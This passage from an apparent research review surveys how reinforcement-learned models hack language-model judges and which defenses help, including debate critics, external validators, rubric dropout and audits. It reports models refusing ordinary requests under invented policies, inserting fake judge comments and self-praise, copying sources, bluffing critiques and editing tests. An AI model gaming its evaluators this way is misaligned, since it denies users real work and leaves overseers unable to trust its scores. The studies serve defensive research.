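In the example, this gives (0.049 − 0.03) / (0.98 − 0.03), or 2 percent, which is correct. But the estimate is sensitive to errors in the assumed false alarm rate. If the developer assumes the judge flags 3 percent of honest runs when it actually flags 4 percent, the calculation gives about 3 percent instead of 2.

### Canceling rewards with an unreliable flag

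If a flag cancels the test reward, 60 percent of the canceled rewards in the example could belong to honest work. Training still strongly favors honesty, because it depends on the average reward for each behavior, and honest work keeps 97 percent of its reward while cheating keeps 2 percent.

The catch rate matters more than the false alarm rate, especially on hard tasks, where honest work rarely passes the tests. If a cheat always passes them, and the judge has a catch rate of 98 percent and a false alarm rate of 3 percent, cheating brings more reward on average only on tasks where honest work succeeds less than about 2 percent of the time. If the catch rate falls 25 points to 73 percent, that threshold rises to about 28 percent. Quan and colleagues found a drop of about this size when they tested judges on tool-using agents instead of other examples. A developer who relied on a judge's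 accuracy on short answers could therefore reward cheating on most difficult agent tasks.

These averages are also a reliable guide only if the judge's mistakes are spread evenly. Suppose the judge flags every correction of a faulty test but no other legitimate action. Its false alarm rate could still be only 3 percent, but the agent would never be rewarded for correcting faulty tests and would learn to leave them alone. Similarly, if the 2 percent of cheats that the judge misses all use the same trick, that trick keeps its full reward. Training can then make the trick more common, so the judge may catch a smaller share of cheats than the developer measured before training.

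## Do agents learn to fool the judge instead?

Developers usually measure a judge's accuracy on attempts by agents that never trained against it. Sceptics of judge models argue that such tests overestimate how accurate the judge will be when agents do train against it. A judge is a large neural network whose output is badly wrong for some inputs. Reinforcement learning samples a huge number of attempts and reinforces whichever score highest, so in effect it searches for those inputs.

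Suppose a judge wrongly gives full marks to one answer in 10,000. A test on 500 answers would miss this error about 95 percent of the time, but a training run of a million answers would include it about 100 times. Each wrongly rewarded answer would score well above the other attempts in its group and get a large advantage, so training would make such answers more frequent.

Karpathy's warning about progress scores from a language model would apply to its critiques too. The same network produces both, so an input that causes a mistake in one will probably cause a mistake in the other.

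In 2025, language-model judges often passed answers containing only a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase, even when they had the correct answer for comparison. A simple filter can reject these empty answers, but sceptics argue that it removes only one error, and that agents can still learn to exploit others during training.

### Judges that reason before they score

A judge that reasons before scoring might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on ordinary chat requests in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. (This is a different group from the ones that developed GDPO and HINT.) Like Gao and colleagues, they treated the scores of one "gold" judge, in this case gpt-oss-120b, as the truth.

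The gold judge scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, and then got rewards for scores close to the gold judge's. The researchers then trained three small chat models with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, using the smaller judges' scores as rewards.

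Most chat models trained against a non-reasoning judge eventually got a perfect 9 from it. Their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Using a larger judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

With the reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the high scores were misleading.

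The version of Llama-3.1-8B trained against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge stopped doing what users asked. When a user requested a 350-word essay about which habits to change to become successful, it refused, claiming that platform policy forbade writing text. It then added an end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy banning exactly what the user had requested. The researchers inspected about 100 answers and found the same strategy in all of them.

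The gold judge gave these refusals high scores. Its instructions already contained rules against such tricks, because the researchers had seen similar ones in preliminary experiments. They then added rules aimed at this trick, but the judge still didn't catch it.

A judge's agreement with the gold judge before training was a poor guide to what would happen. On the scale used here, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce:

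| Judge used for training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Similar hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Similar hacking |
| 8B, imitated brief reasoning | 79.9 | Severe hacking |
| 8B, imitated medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Better, but below full-length reasoning |
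| 4B, imitated full-length reasoning | 85.9 | Very high |
| 8B, imitated full-length reasoning | 89.3 | Very high |

The judge with rubrics agreed with the gold judge slightly more than any other judge did, but models still learned to hack it. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, where they used four automatic checkers to reward the steps of a medical search agent. Whether a checker gave a usable training signal depended on how its outputs were distributed during training, not on its accuracy in a separate test.

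The table also suggests why the reasoning judges seemed to work so well. Only the judges that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning at length produced models with very high gold scores. Perhaps they learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a trick that fooled them also fooled the gold judge. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, but if it's correct, the many other judges that learn by imitating a stronger model could have the same problem.

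### Why a second judge may not notice

Developers often check for judge hacking by having a different judge evaluate the trained model, but that check would have missed the hacking in this experiment. Liu and colleagues ran the Llama model on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark whose requests came from a different source than those used in training. Its judge, GPT-4.1, had no part in the training and compared each answer with another model's instead of scoring it alone. GPT-4.1 still preferred the Llama model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 percent of the time in creative writing. This ranked the small Llama model above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3, even though it refused to write.

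The trick worked less well on the benchmark's difficult prompts, where the model scored 39 percent. But another Llama model, trained against a reasoning judge that compares pairs of answers, scored 91 percent in creative writing and 86 percent on the difficult prompts, about the same as o3. Its answers included made-up requirements, which they met but the other model's answers might not. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's requirements.

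A second judge helps only if its errors differ from the first judge's. Suppose each of two judges misses 5 percent of cheats. If their errors are independent, only 0.25 percent of cheats get past both. But training steers the agent towards cheats that the first judge misses, so the second judge's usefulness depends on how many of those it catches. If it misses 80 percent of them, most of them will still get past both judges.

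*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that systems can learn to satisfy a judge, which makes the judge useful for building those systems but unreliable for evaluating them. On this view, a judge's score is valid only for systems that someone has verified to be independent of the judge.

This also makes good results harder to interpret. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes training customer-support agents with a reward that included 14 yes-or-no checks. The researchers derived these checks from professional assessors' reviews of 674 answers. When the checks replaced a general score for following the rules, the hallucination rate fell from 12.3 to 8.1 percent. The improvement may well be real, but a judge measured the hallucinations, so the figure alone can't rule out that the agents learned what judges overlook.

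The Arena-Hard result may depend on weaknesses that the gold judge and GPT-4.1 share but other judges don't, since both are OpenAI models from 2025. The researchers' other two chat models didn't do nearly as well on the benchmark. All the outputs were single chat replies, and anyone who read a few would notice the refusals. A coding agent that refused to write code would fail its tests, so this trick wouldn't work if the reward also depended on the tests.

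### Twelve pairs of policies and judges

Math problems with known answers let researchers measure judge hacking without a second judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The experiment covered 12 policy-judge pairs, using judges from several model families with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

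Each judge received a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and had to say whether the final answer was correct. The reward depended on how much more probable the judge considered "Yes" than "No". The judge's weights stayed fixed. These are the results for five of the pairs after 150 training steps, measured on 200 problems that weren't part of the training:

| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUROC before training | Answers accepted (percent) | Answers correct (percent) |
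|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 68 → 100 | 33 → 9 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 69 → 90 | 61 → 59 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 66 → 78 | 61 → 61 |

In the second row, the judge ended up accepting 91 percent of the answers although only 25 percent were correct, so at least 66 percent of all answers were both wrong and accepted. Across all 12 pairs, average accuracy was no more than 4 points above its starting value at any checkpoint, and with 200 problems a gain of that size could be chance.

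To check whether the policies would have improved with a perfect judge, Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the correct answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points, and the smaller one gained 2.2, which isn't distinguishable from zero. The jump from 57 to 91 percent is still good evidence that the smaller policy fooled the judge, but the judge may not be the reason that policy didn't improve. The larger policy's results are better evidence that the judge prevented an improvement. The weakest judges also did clear harm. With one of them, the smaller policy's accuracy fell to 9 percent, while it stayed at 32 percent with correct rewards.

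Unlike the refusals in the chat experiment, the answers that fooled the judges looked normal. In one problem, the policy had to find how many pictures three children drew in total. It correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but added these up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. Someone skimming the training transcripts could easily miss such an error. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, also argues that when a judge is shown an answer, its verdict isn't a reliable guide to whether the answer is correct.

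Accuracy during training can be misleading as well. It rose in 11 of the 12 pairs, in one case from 24 to 39 percent. During training, a policy picks its words partly at random, so it sometimes gets a problem wrong that it would solve by always choosing the most probable word. In the four pairs that Wang checked, the policies had mostly become more consistent, with no detectable improvement in the answers they gave when always choosing the most probable word. The rise therefore isn't evidence that a policy has learned more mathematics. It isn't a sign of hacking either, because training with correct rewards had the same effect at first.

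### Does a stronger judge help?

Judge hacking might depend mainly on the gap between the judge's ability and the agent's, or it might depend on the judge alone. In the first case, a developer would need a stronger judge each time the agent improved.

To compare these explanations, Wang calculated how many of the wrong answers a judge could newly be fooled into accepting:

h = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

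FPR₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted before training, and FPR is the share it accepts later. The 3-billion-parameter judge accepted about 27 percent of the smaller policy's wrong answers before training and 86 percent late in training, so h was about 0.8.

Judges with a higher AUROC before training had a lower h at the end. The rank correlation was −0.69, where −1 would mean the two orders were exactly reversed. The correlation with the gap in ability was weaker (−0.30) and could be zero.

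Two pairs chosen in advance also count against the gap explanation. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the small policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger policy, yet h reached 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner in training with the smaller judge. Twelve pairs are too few to formally separate the two explanations, though. The judge was also at least as large as the policy in nearly all of them, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that are more capable than their judges.

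Size isn't a reliable measure of a judge's quality either. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended with h at 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 against the smaller policy. Even the best of them accepted 47 percent of the policy's wrong answers late in training, up from 16 percent at the start.

These judges were much weaker than the ones developers would use today, and they had to answer yes or no without reasoning first. A judge that added up 5, 8 and 28 would probably have noticed the mistake. The experiment shows how hacking develops when a judge can't check its work, but the percentages don't apply to judges that can.

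### Copying the source to please the judge

Systems that look up documents and write answers from them can get a good rating from a judge more easily, by copying sentences from the documents. Judges of these systems often check whether an answer is faithful, meaning that the documents support it. A copied sentence is almost always faithful, whether or not it answers the question.

Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained such systems with GRPO and GDPO. The reward came from easily computed measures of word use that stood in for the judges' criteria, not from a judge. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when training targets those criteria, but not how well a particular judge would have resisted being fooled if it had supplied the reward.

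On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, the model answered correctly 51 percent of the time before training. The trained policies averaged 21 percent, counting only answers that a policy stated itself. Policies that copied more tended to be less accurate, although a judge of faithfulness would have rated the copied text highly. If a policy gave its answer before it started copying, the copied text added clutter but left the answer intact.

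A common precaution, a penalty for bad formatting, made the copying worse. When Nagori added the penalty, the copying rate was 99 percent, compared with 27 percent for a cleaning step alone. One widely used measure of faithfulness also returned no score for 28 to 41 percent of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4 to 7 percent of the untrained model's answers to the same questions. The average faithfulness score therefore left out many of the answers a developer would most need to check.

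*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) supports the sceptics' claim about patches more directly. A 9-billion-parameter model trained to raise a faithfulness reward learned to copy. A penalty for copying reduced the copying rate from 73 to 12 percent, but the share of empty statements rose from 18 to 67 percent, and the model declined to answer 65 percent of the questions. Its faithfulness reward was still 92 percent. A penalty for moving away from the starting model kept copying at its original level, but answers became shorter and emptier, and the model refused more often.

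The researchers blame part of this on GRPO's crude credit assignment, which reinforces a copied sentence whenever the whole answer gets a high reward.

### Do separate criteria make judges harder to fool?

A judge that checks several criteria gives an agent more to satisfy, but each criterion has its own loopholes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested this on medical and scientific questions, comparing the judge used in training with a panel of three stronger judges. When the training judge was weak, the training reward rose a lot, but the panel's scores didn't rise to match.

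The models exploited a few kinds of judging error. Judges gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, counted things the answer only implied, or accepted text on roughly the right topic. In the bug example, a judge would be prone to the first error on a criterion such as "fixes the rounding for charges and refunds", because attempt C fixes only the charges.

Stronger judges greatly reduced this exploitation but didn't end it, and they couldn't make up for what the rubric left out. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without a rubric rated those answers worse overall. The judges on both sides of this comparison are language models, so the panel could have missed some hacks too.

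A rubric can also fail because the judge accepts an answer's claims about itself. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a judge sometimes gave high scores to answers that claimed to be correct. The researchers then told the judge to ignore such claims and to quote supporting text for each criterion about content, which lowered the scores. The fake self-assessments in the chat experiment exploited the same weakness, but here changing the instructions did help.

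More encouragingly, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Chasing the Tail* that rubric-based rewards substantially reduced overoptimization. They argue that the main problem is telling excellent answers from good ones, since training pushes a model towards the answers with the highest scores. They therefore wrote their rubrics by comparing strong, varied answers. The two sets of results are compatible if a well-designed rubric delays or reduces hacking without preventing it.

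### What happens with agents

Most experiments so far have involved short answers, but some have tested agents. In *Maco-RL* (2026), which trains agents on a mix of tasks, reward repeatedly collapsed on one set of tasks. The researchers attribute this partly to a language-model judge that was too lenient about invalid tool calls. They added stricter programmatic checks, shortened the attempts, and ended an attempt with zero reward as soon as the agent made a malformed call. Training then remained stable for 100 steps.

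The same agents also exploited rewards in ways that didn't depend on the judge, so removing it would not have stopped these exploits. In 43 percent of the successful attempts on a set of coding tasks in one early run, the agent had recovered the reference solution from places such as leftover copies of the source code.

Scoring the process doesn't guarantee protection either. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used a task for which a checker could calculate the correct process reward exactly. Training on that reward raised the true score from 0.73 to an average of 0.87. When the model was trained on a weakened version of the checker instead, the true score fell to 0.67 while the weakened checker's score reached 0.94. The model's answers contained more citations but their length was normal, so a developer watching for unusually long answers would have missed the hack.

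How much an agent gains by fooling a judge also depends on how the judge's verdict affects the reward. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a judge examined only coding submissions that had already passed the tests, and canceled the reward if it found reward hacking. An agent that fools this judge can keep the reward for a hack that passed the tests, but it can't earn a reward for code that fails them. An agent can gain much more by fooling a judge that determines the whole reward.

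### Would a written critique change the incentive?

The experiments by Liu and colleagues test part of this idea, because their reasoning judges wrote out an assessment before each score. But the chat models learned only from the scores and never received the assessments. The experiments therefore show that reasoning before a verdict doesn't prevent judge hacking, but not what happens when a model learns from the critique itself.

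In theory, SDPO could be less likely than GRPO to reinforce a trick that fools the judge. Suppose a judge scores four attempts and gives 0.9 to one that fools it and 0.2 to each of the others. GRPO gives the attempt that fooled the judge an advantage of +1.73, so training reinforces the trick. SDPO compares the model's probabilities with and without the critique. If the judge overlooks the trick, those probabilities may barely change, in which case the trick's advantage is close to zero and training neither reinforces nor discourages it.

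That protection is incomplete. If the critique praises the trick, the agent can still become more likely to use it. The trick may also become a larger share of what the agent does if training corrects the honest mistakes that the judge notices but not the trick. A critique that leads to a numerical reward, as with Agent-RRM, doesn't have this protection.

Fan and colleagues trained tool-using agents with written critiques, but they didn't measure whether the agents had learned to mislead Agent-RRM. To test the sceptics' prediction on the kind of judge they are most often asked about, researchers would have to train an agent on long tasks for well over a thousand training steps, with critiques that cover several dimensions, and compare the judge's assessments with ground truth throughout. The training would have to be that long because the chat models' scores in the reasoning-judge experiment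 rose slowly and steadily through step 500, and rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps.

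## What keeps a judge reliable during training?

In most of the experiments above, the judge stayed the same while the policy kept changing, so a policy that found a weakness in the judge could exploit it for the rest of training. Researchers have tried giving the judge an assistant that criticizes each answer, varying the criteria from step to step, and having a program determine part of the reward. Developers can also retrain the judge or audit its verdicts. Almost all the evidence comes from math problems, short programs and written answers, not from agents on long tasks.

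### An opponent that looks for errors

In Wang's experiment on school math, a judge accepted a solution that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. It would probably have rejected the solution if someone had pointed to that line. Debate, a training method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, relies on errors being easier to check than to find. One model gives an answer, an opponent attacks it, and a judge that may be weaker than both decides.

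*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether debate protects a judge during training. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model supplies the reward.) A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model both solved competition-style math problems as the generator and attacked solutions as the critic. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. It could solve about 67 percent of the test problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model judged a stronger one.

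Each debate had four steps:

1. The generator reasoned in private and wrote a solution.
2. The critic read the solution, reasoned in private and wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge read the problem, the solution and the critique, and decided whether the final answer was correct. It did this eight times.
4. The generator's reward, r, was the share of the eight verdicts in its favor. The critic's reward was 1 − r.

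If six of the eight verdicts favored the generator, it got 0.75 and the critic got 0.25. The researchers trained the critic by sampling several critiques of the same solution. They trained the generator by sampling several solutions to the same problem and having the critic attack each one. They used the correct answers only to measure the results, not in this training.

Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent with the judge alone and 74.7 percent with the critic. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider what happened after the peak more important than the gain of only two points. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Adding the critic kept accuracy near its peak. This stability matters most on tasks without known answers, where a developer can't tell when to stop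 training.

The judge's verdicts also stayed informative for much longer with a critic. The measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which a judge can't score well by passing everything. It is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts are no better than chance.

Without a critic, the generator learned to insert fake judge comments into its solutions, and about 90 percent of them contained such comments by the time training was 30 percent complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the generator didn't learn to fake comments, but it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

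The comparison has some weaknesses. It pools three runs without a critic and four with one, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain the difference in peak accuracy is. They also cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and spent half of each batch on the critic. Slower training can delay hacking by itself, so a baseline that learned equally slowly would make a better comparison. However, when they matched earlier and later versions of the two players against each other, both seemed to have stopped improving by about 40 percent of the way through training. Accuracy held up after that, which slow learning alone doesn't easily explain.

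### Keeping the contest balanced

As with the judges of agents, the training signal depends on the gap between *a*, the share of correct solutions the judge passes, and *b*, the share of wrong ones it passes. A good critic lowers *b* much more than *a*. A critic that can make the judge reject any solution pushes both towards zero, so the generator gets almost the same reward whatever it writes.

Something similar happened in preliminary runs without word limits. The critiques grew much longer, and the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will hack the judge unless developers restrict them. Their word limits prevented this, although critics allowed 150 words used more bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated.

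A drawback of the limits is that a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain. The sample critiques of attempts B and C are roughly 90 and 130 words long, so they would fit, but a critique of several connected mistakes in a 200-step run might not.

The critic also learned to criticize correct solutions. Its standard prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct work, and early in training it often did. Later it rarely confirmed that a solution was correct, and complained about ambiguities such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Critics with a more adversarial prompt ended up behaving the same way. Training also overrode the prompts of generators told to give wrong answers, which reached about the same peak accuracy as other generators.

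Debate can therefore improve the judge's score without producing critiques that an agent should learn from. In the bug example, the critic would earn a reward for pointing out the edited test in attempt B, but also for persuading the judge to fail attempt A, the honest fix. If a developer fed these critiques back to the agent, some would discourage good work.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. This made it much easier to fool, even with a critic. Letting the generator reply to the critique did not help the normal judge, but it brought the weakened judge nearly back to the accuracy that the normal judge had achieved with a single critique. The arguments were poor, however. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the generator answered with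 capital letters and accusations.

A judge also has to be good enough to follow the argument. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with "consultancy", in which one model argues to the judge unopposed. On code, logic and math, debate helped when the judge was above a certain level of ability, as with Claude Opus 4.5 judging Opus 4.6. Kenton and colleagues describe another condition from the same group's research, that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That research used debate only to evaluate answers and didn't train the debaters.

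### Knowing the answer and convincing the judge

A critic can recognize an error and still fail to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested this by freezing the generator and training only the critic, using the correct answers. The critic learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict.

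They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the critic's arguments rarely changed them. The task was also harder than ordinary debate, because the critic had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. This suggests that, for a developer with some labeled data, training a model to give the verdict itself may be more efficient than training it to advise a fixed judge.

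Simpler changes didn't reduce hacking. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one made the policy hack the judge faster. Having the generator write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and led to worse hacking later. Debates with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone.

### When critics learn to bluff

Kenton and colleagues compare their study with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a generator and a critic on math problems with a weaker judge but got a less encouraging result. Although the generator's accuracy rose, the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious critiques. It called correct solutions inadequate in strong, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more of them. In a four-turn version, the critic learned to call the solution correct at first and then attack it in the final turn, when the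 generator could no longer reply.

Wells and colleagues used a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on easier problems than Kenton and colleagues did. The model had largely mastered these problems before training, which Kenton and colleagues think is why Wells's group had to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The problems Kenton's group used were hard enough that both roles had room to improve. Their critics were also limited to 150 words, whereas 768 tokens leave room for several hundred.

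Problem difficulty could matter a lot. If 95 percent of solutions are correct, a critic that attacks only real errors can earn an average of at most 0.05, and any further reward must come from misleading the judge. In the DeepMind experiment, at least a quarter of solutions were wrong even when accuracy peaked, so honest criticism could earn several times as much. Limiting the model's reasoning creates more errors but also makes them harder for the critic to find. Difficulty is a plausible explanation, but neither group tested it by varying difficulty and word limits separately.

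In both experiments, critics learned to mislead the judge when they could, and the generator still improved. Misleading critiques may be acceptable if a developer wants only better solutions, but not if the critiques are part of the product.

### Letting an outside check decide

In debate, the players can still win by persuasion because a language model makes the decision. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by using an external validator. The critic reads an answer and names one thing that is probably wrong, such as a fact in a biography or an input that a program can't handle, and the validator checks that claim. If the error is real, the critic gets 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise the scores are reversed.

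One check can be enough because a single failure makes an answer incorrect. If R(c) is 1 when the answer passes check c and 0 when it fails, the answer's score is

min R(c) over all checks c

A long answer may require thousands of checks, and a program may have infinitely many possible inputs. The critic looks for the check that the answer is most likely to fail, so the validator doesn't have to run the rest.

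For attempt C, the critic could propose a refund of $100 in three payments. The validator would run the code, get $99.99, and reward the critic. For attempt B, an ordinary charge of $100 would expose the bug, even though the edited tests pass. If attempt A handles every case, no proposal succeeds and the generator wins. Confident language doesn't help the critic. But attempts C and D both get 0, so this method doesn't reward partial progress.

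Wu and colleagues first tested RLAC by having models write biographies. With Qwen3-8B and eight-sentence biographies, RLAC raised the share of correct facts from 65 to 89 percent, using 77,000 calls to the validator. Checking every fact during training reached 87 percent with 439,000 calls, and training against a fixed reward model reached only 72 percent. The test covered just 50 people, so RLAC's two-point lead over checking every fact matters less than the saving in calls.

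On code, the method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on several benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2 percent. Ordinary training on test results reached 52.3 percent using 11 times as many problems and about 40 times as many test runs. These gains are small, and none of the tasks involved a tool-using agent.

The critic had to keep learning. When the researchers froze it, the share of its proposed tests that exposed real errors fell from 42 to 34 percent within three rounds, while the share for a critic that kept training stayed above 39 percent. When a smaller model was used to write biographies, the generator trained against a frozen critic got a slightly higher share of its facts right (82.5 percent against 81.7), but it did so by writing less, with about 18 correct facts per biography instead of 22.

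The effect on final code quality was less clear. On HumanEval, a test of 164 short programs, the trained critic led to 93.3 percent correct and the frozen one to 92.1 percent, a difference of two problems. Kenton and colleagues also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who found that optimizing the critic added little. That experiment picked the best of many sampled responses instead of training the models, which may explain why its result differs from DeepMind's.

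RLAC also depends on a reliable validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's results with random ones, the share of correct facts ended slightly lower than it started. A coding agent's environment can supply many useful checks, such as running a function or comparing a file with its original version. These checks can't determine whether a report emphasizes the right findings, so the developer would need a judge for that, and the agent could learn to exploit that judge.

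### Changing the criteria at every step

Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from a judge rose almost as much on new problems as on the training problems, whereas training on correct answers left a much larger gap. They suggest this is because a trick that fools a judge often works on any problem, while a mathematical skill may help with only a few.

Rubrics are vulnerable to this because generic criteria, such as "well-organized", recur in many prompts. An agent can satisfy them all with one template. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, make this less profitable by ignoring a random part of the rubric at every training step. The reward is

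R = Σ mₖwₖsₖ / Σ mₖwₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it. The mask mₖ is 1 for criteria that count at this step and 0 for the rest. All answers to the same prompt share one mask, because GRPO couldn't compare them fairly if they were scored on different criteria. The judge still assesses every criterion in a single call, so the method adds almost no overhead.

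Randomly dropping criteria makes rewards that depend on a single criterion less predictable, without changing which answers score higher on average. Suppose one answer gains four points from a single criterion, and another gains one point from each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50 percent chance of counting, both answers gain two points on average, but the first gets either four points or nothing, while the second usually gets between one and three. The researchers think this slows the learning of narrow tricks more than the learning of broad improvements, though they call the idea motivating intuition, not an established mechanism.

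They trained Qwen3 models at Scale AI on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded answers to questions from separate benchmarks. These were its average scores for the 8-billion-parameter models late in training, along with their peaks:

| Training | Medical: peak | Medical: late | Science: peak | Science: late |
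|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30 percent dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50 percent dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. From its peak to the end of the 600 steps, the science model lost 21.5 points with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. On the medical task, dropping 60 percent of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because too few remained to cover what mattered. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, and the stronger model's scores aren't ground truth. Still, some form of dropout helped at every model size they tried.

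If a rubric states the same requirement twice, dropping each criterion independently with 50 percent probability removes both copies only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together removes both half the time and improved the scores further. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad ones did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

Dropout is unsuitable for a rule that cancels the reward for cheating. If the judge catches 98 percent of cheats but dropout leaves the rule out of half the steps, cheating keeps 51 percent of its reward on average, compared with 2 percent without dropout. Dropout is better suited to criteria that add up to a score, where no single one is essential.

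### Anchoring the reward in a program

Another way to limit the effect of a judge's errors is to let a program determine part of the reward. The Qwen Team (2026) did this in *Qwen-AgentWorld* for a model that simulates agents' environments. Given an agent's command, the model predicts what the terminal, website or phone would show next. It doesn't act as an agent itself during this training.

A judge rates each prediction from 1 to 5 for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The average is multiplied by five, so the maximum score is 25. For some of the data, a program also checks the prediction and scores it 0 or 25. The team combines the judge's score and the program's score in a ratio of nine to one.

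The model learned to praise itself inside its predictions. For example, it would add that an operation had "completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", or repeat terms from the judge's instructions. There were three defenses against this: the program's check, whose result praise can't change; a requirement that the judge compare predictable content exactly with the real output; and a filter that hid the model's private reasoning from the judge.

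*Qwen-AgentWorld* describes the program as an anchor against hacking, but the team used all three defenses together, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed. If the nine-to-one ratio is a weighted sum, passing the program's check adds 2.5 points, while praise that raises the judge's score from 15 to 20 adds 4.5. A prediction with such praise could therefore fail the check and still score higher than one that passes without it.

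The anchor is stronger if an answer has to pass the program's tests before the judge's assessment counts, as in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. But attempt C would then get no reward, and attempt B would still reach the judge if the agent could edit those tests.

### Retraining the judge on current outputs

A judge trained on last month's attempts has no examples of a trick the policy learned this week. Developers can collect the policy's latest trajectories, label some of them, and continue training the judge. Wang and colleagues updated MetaRM, the model that rated their judge's critiques, the same way.

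Labeling is the most time-consuming part. At two hours per trajectory, labeling 200 takes 400 hours, and the developer has to repeat the work as the policy changes. Choosing trajectories with unusually high scores helps, because successful hacks will be among them. Using test results as labels would take less time, but it would mean labeling attempt B a success.

Retraining the judge also changes what its scores mean. GRPO compares attempts scored by the same version of the judge, so the change doesn't disrupt individual updates. But the developer can no longer tell from a rising average score whether the agent has improved or the judge has become more lenient. The new judge will also have its own weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues expect debate to scale better than repeated updates, because the critic improves along with the policy, but they didn't compare the two.

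### Auditing a sample

Audits can reveal when a judge's scores no longer reflect how well the agent did, though they don't make the judge harder to fool. At regular intervals, someone checks the judge's verdicts on a random sample of trajectories against better evidence. If an audit of 200 trajectories that the judge passed finds that 20 had failed, then about 10 percent of the judge's passes are wrong, give or take 4 points.

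A sample of that size is much less useful for rare tricks. If one trajectory in 200 contains a trick, a random sample of 200 will miss it 37 percent of the time. Successful tricks spread during training, so a later audit is more likely to find them. Penalizing the cheating that a judge can see may also teach an agent to hide it instead of stopping. The auditor should therefore look at evidence the judge didn't have, such as the final state of the files.

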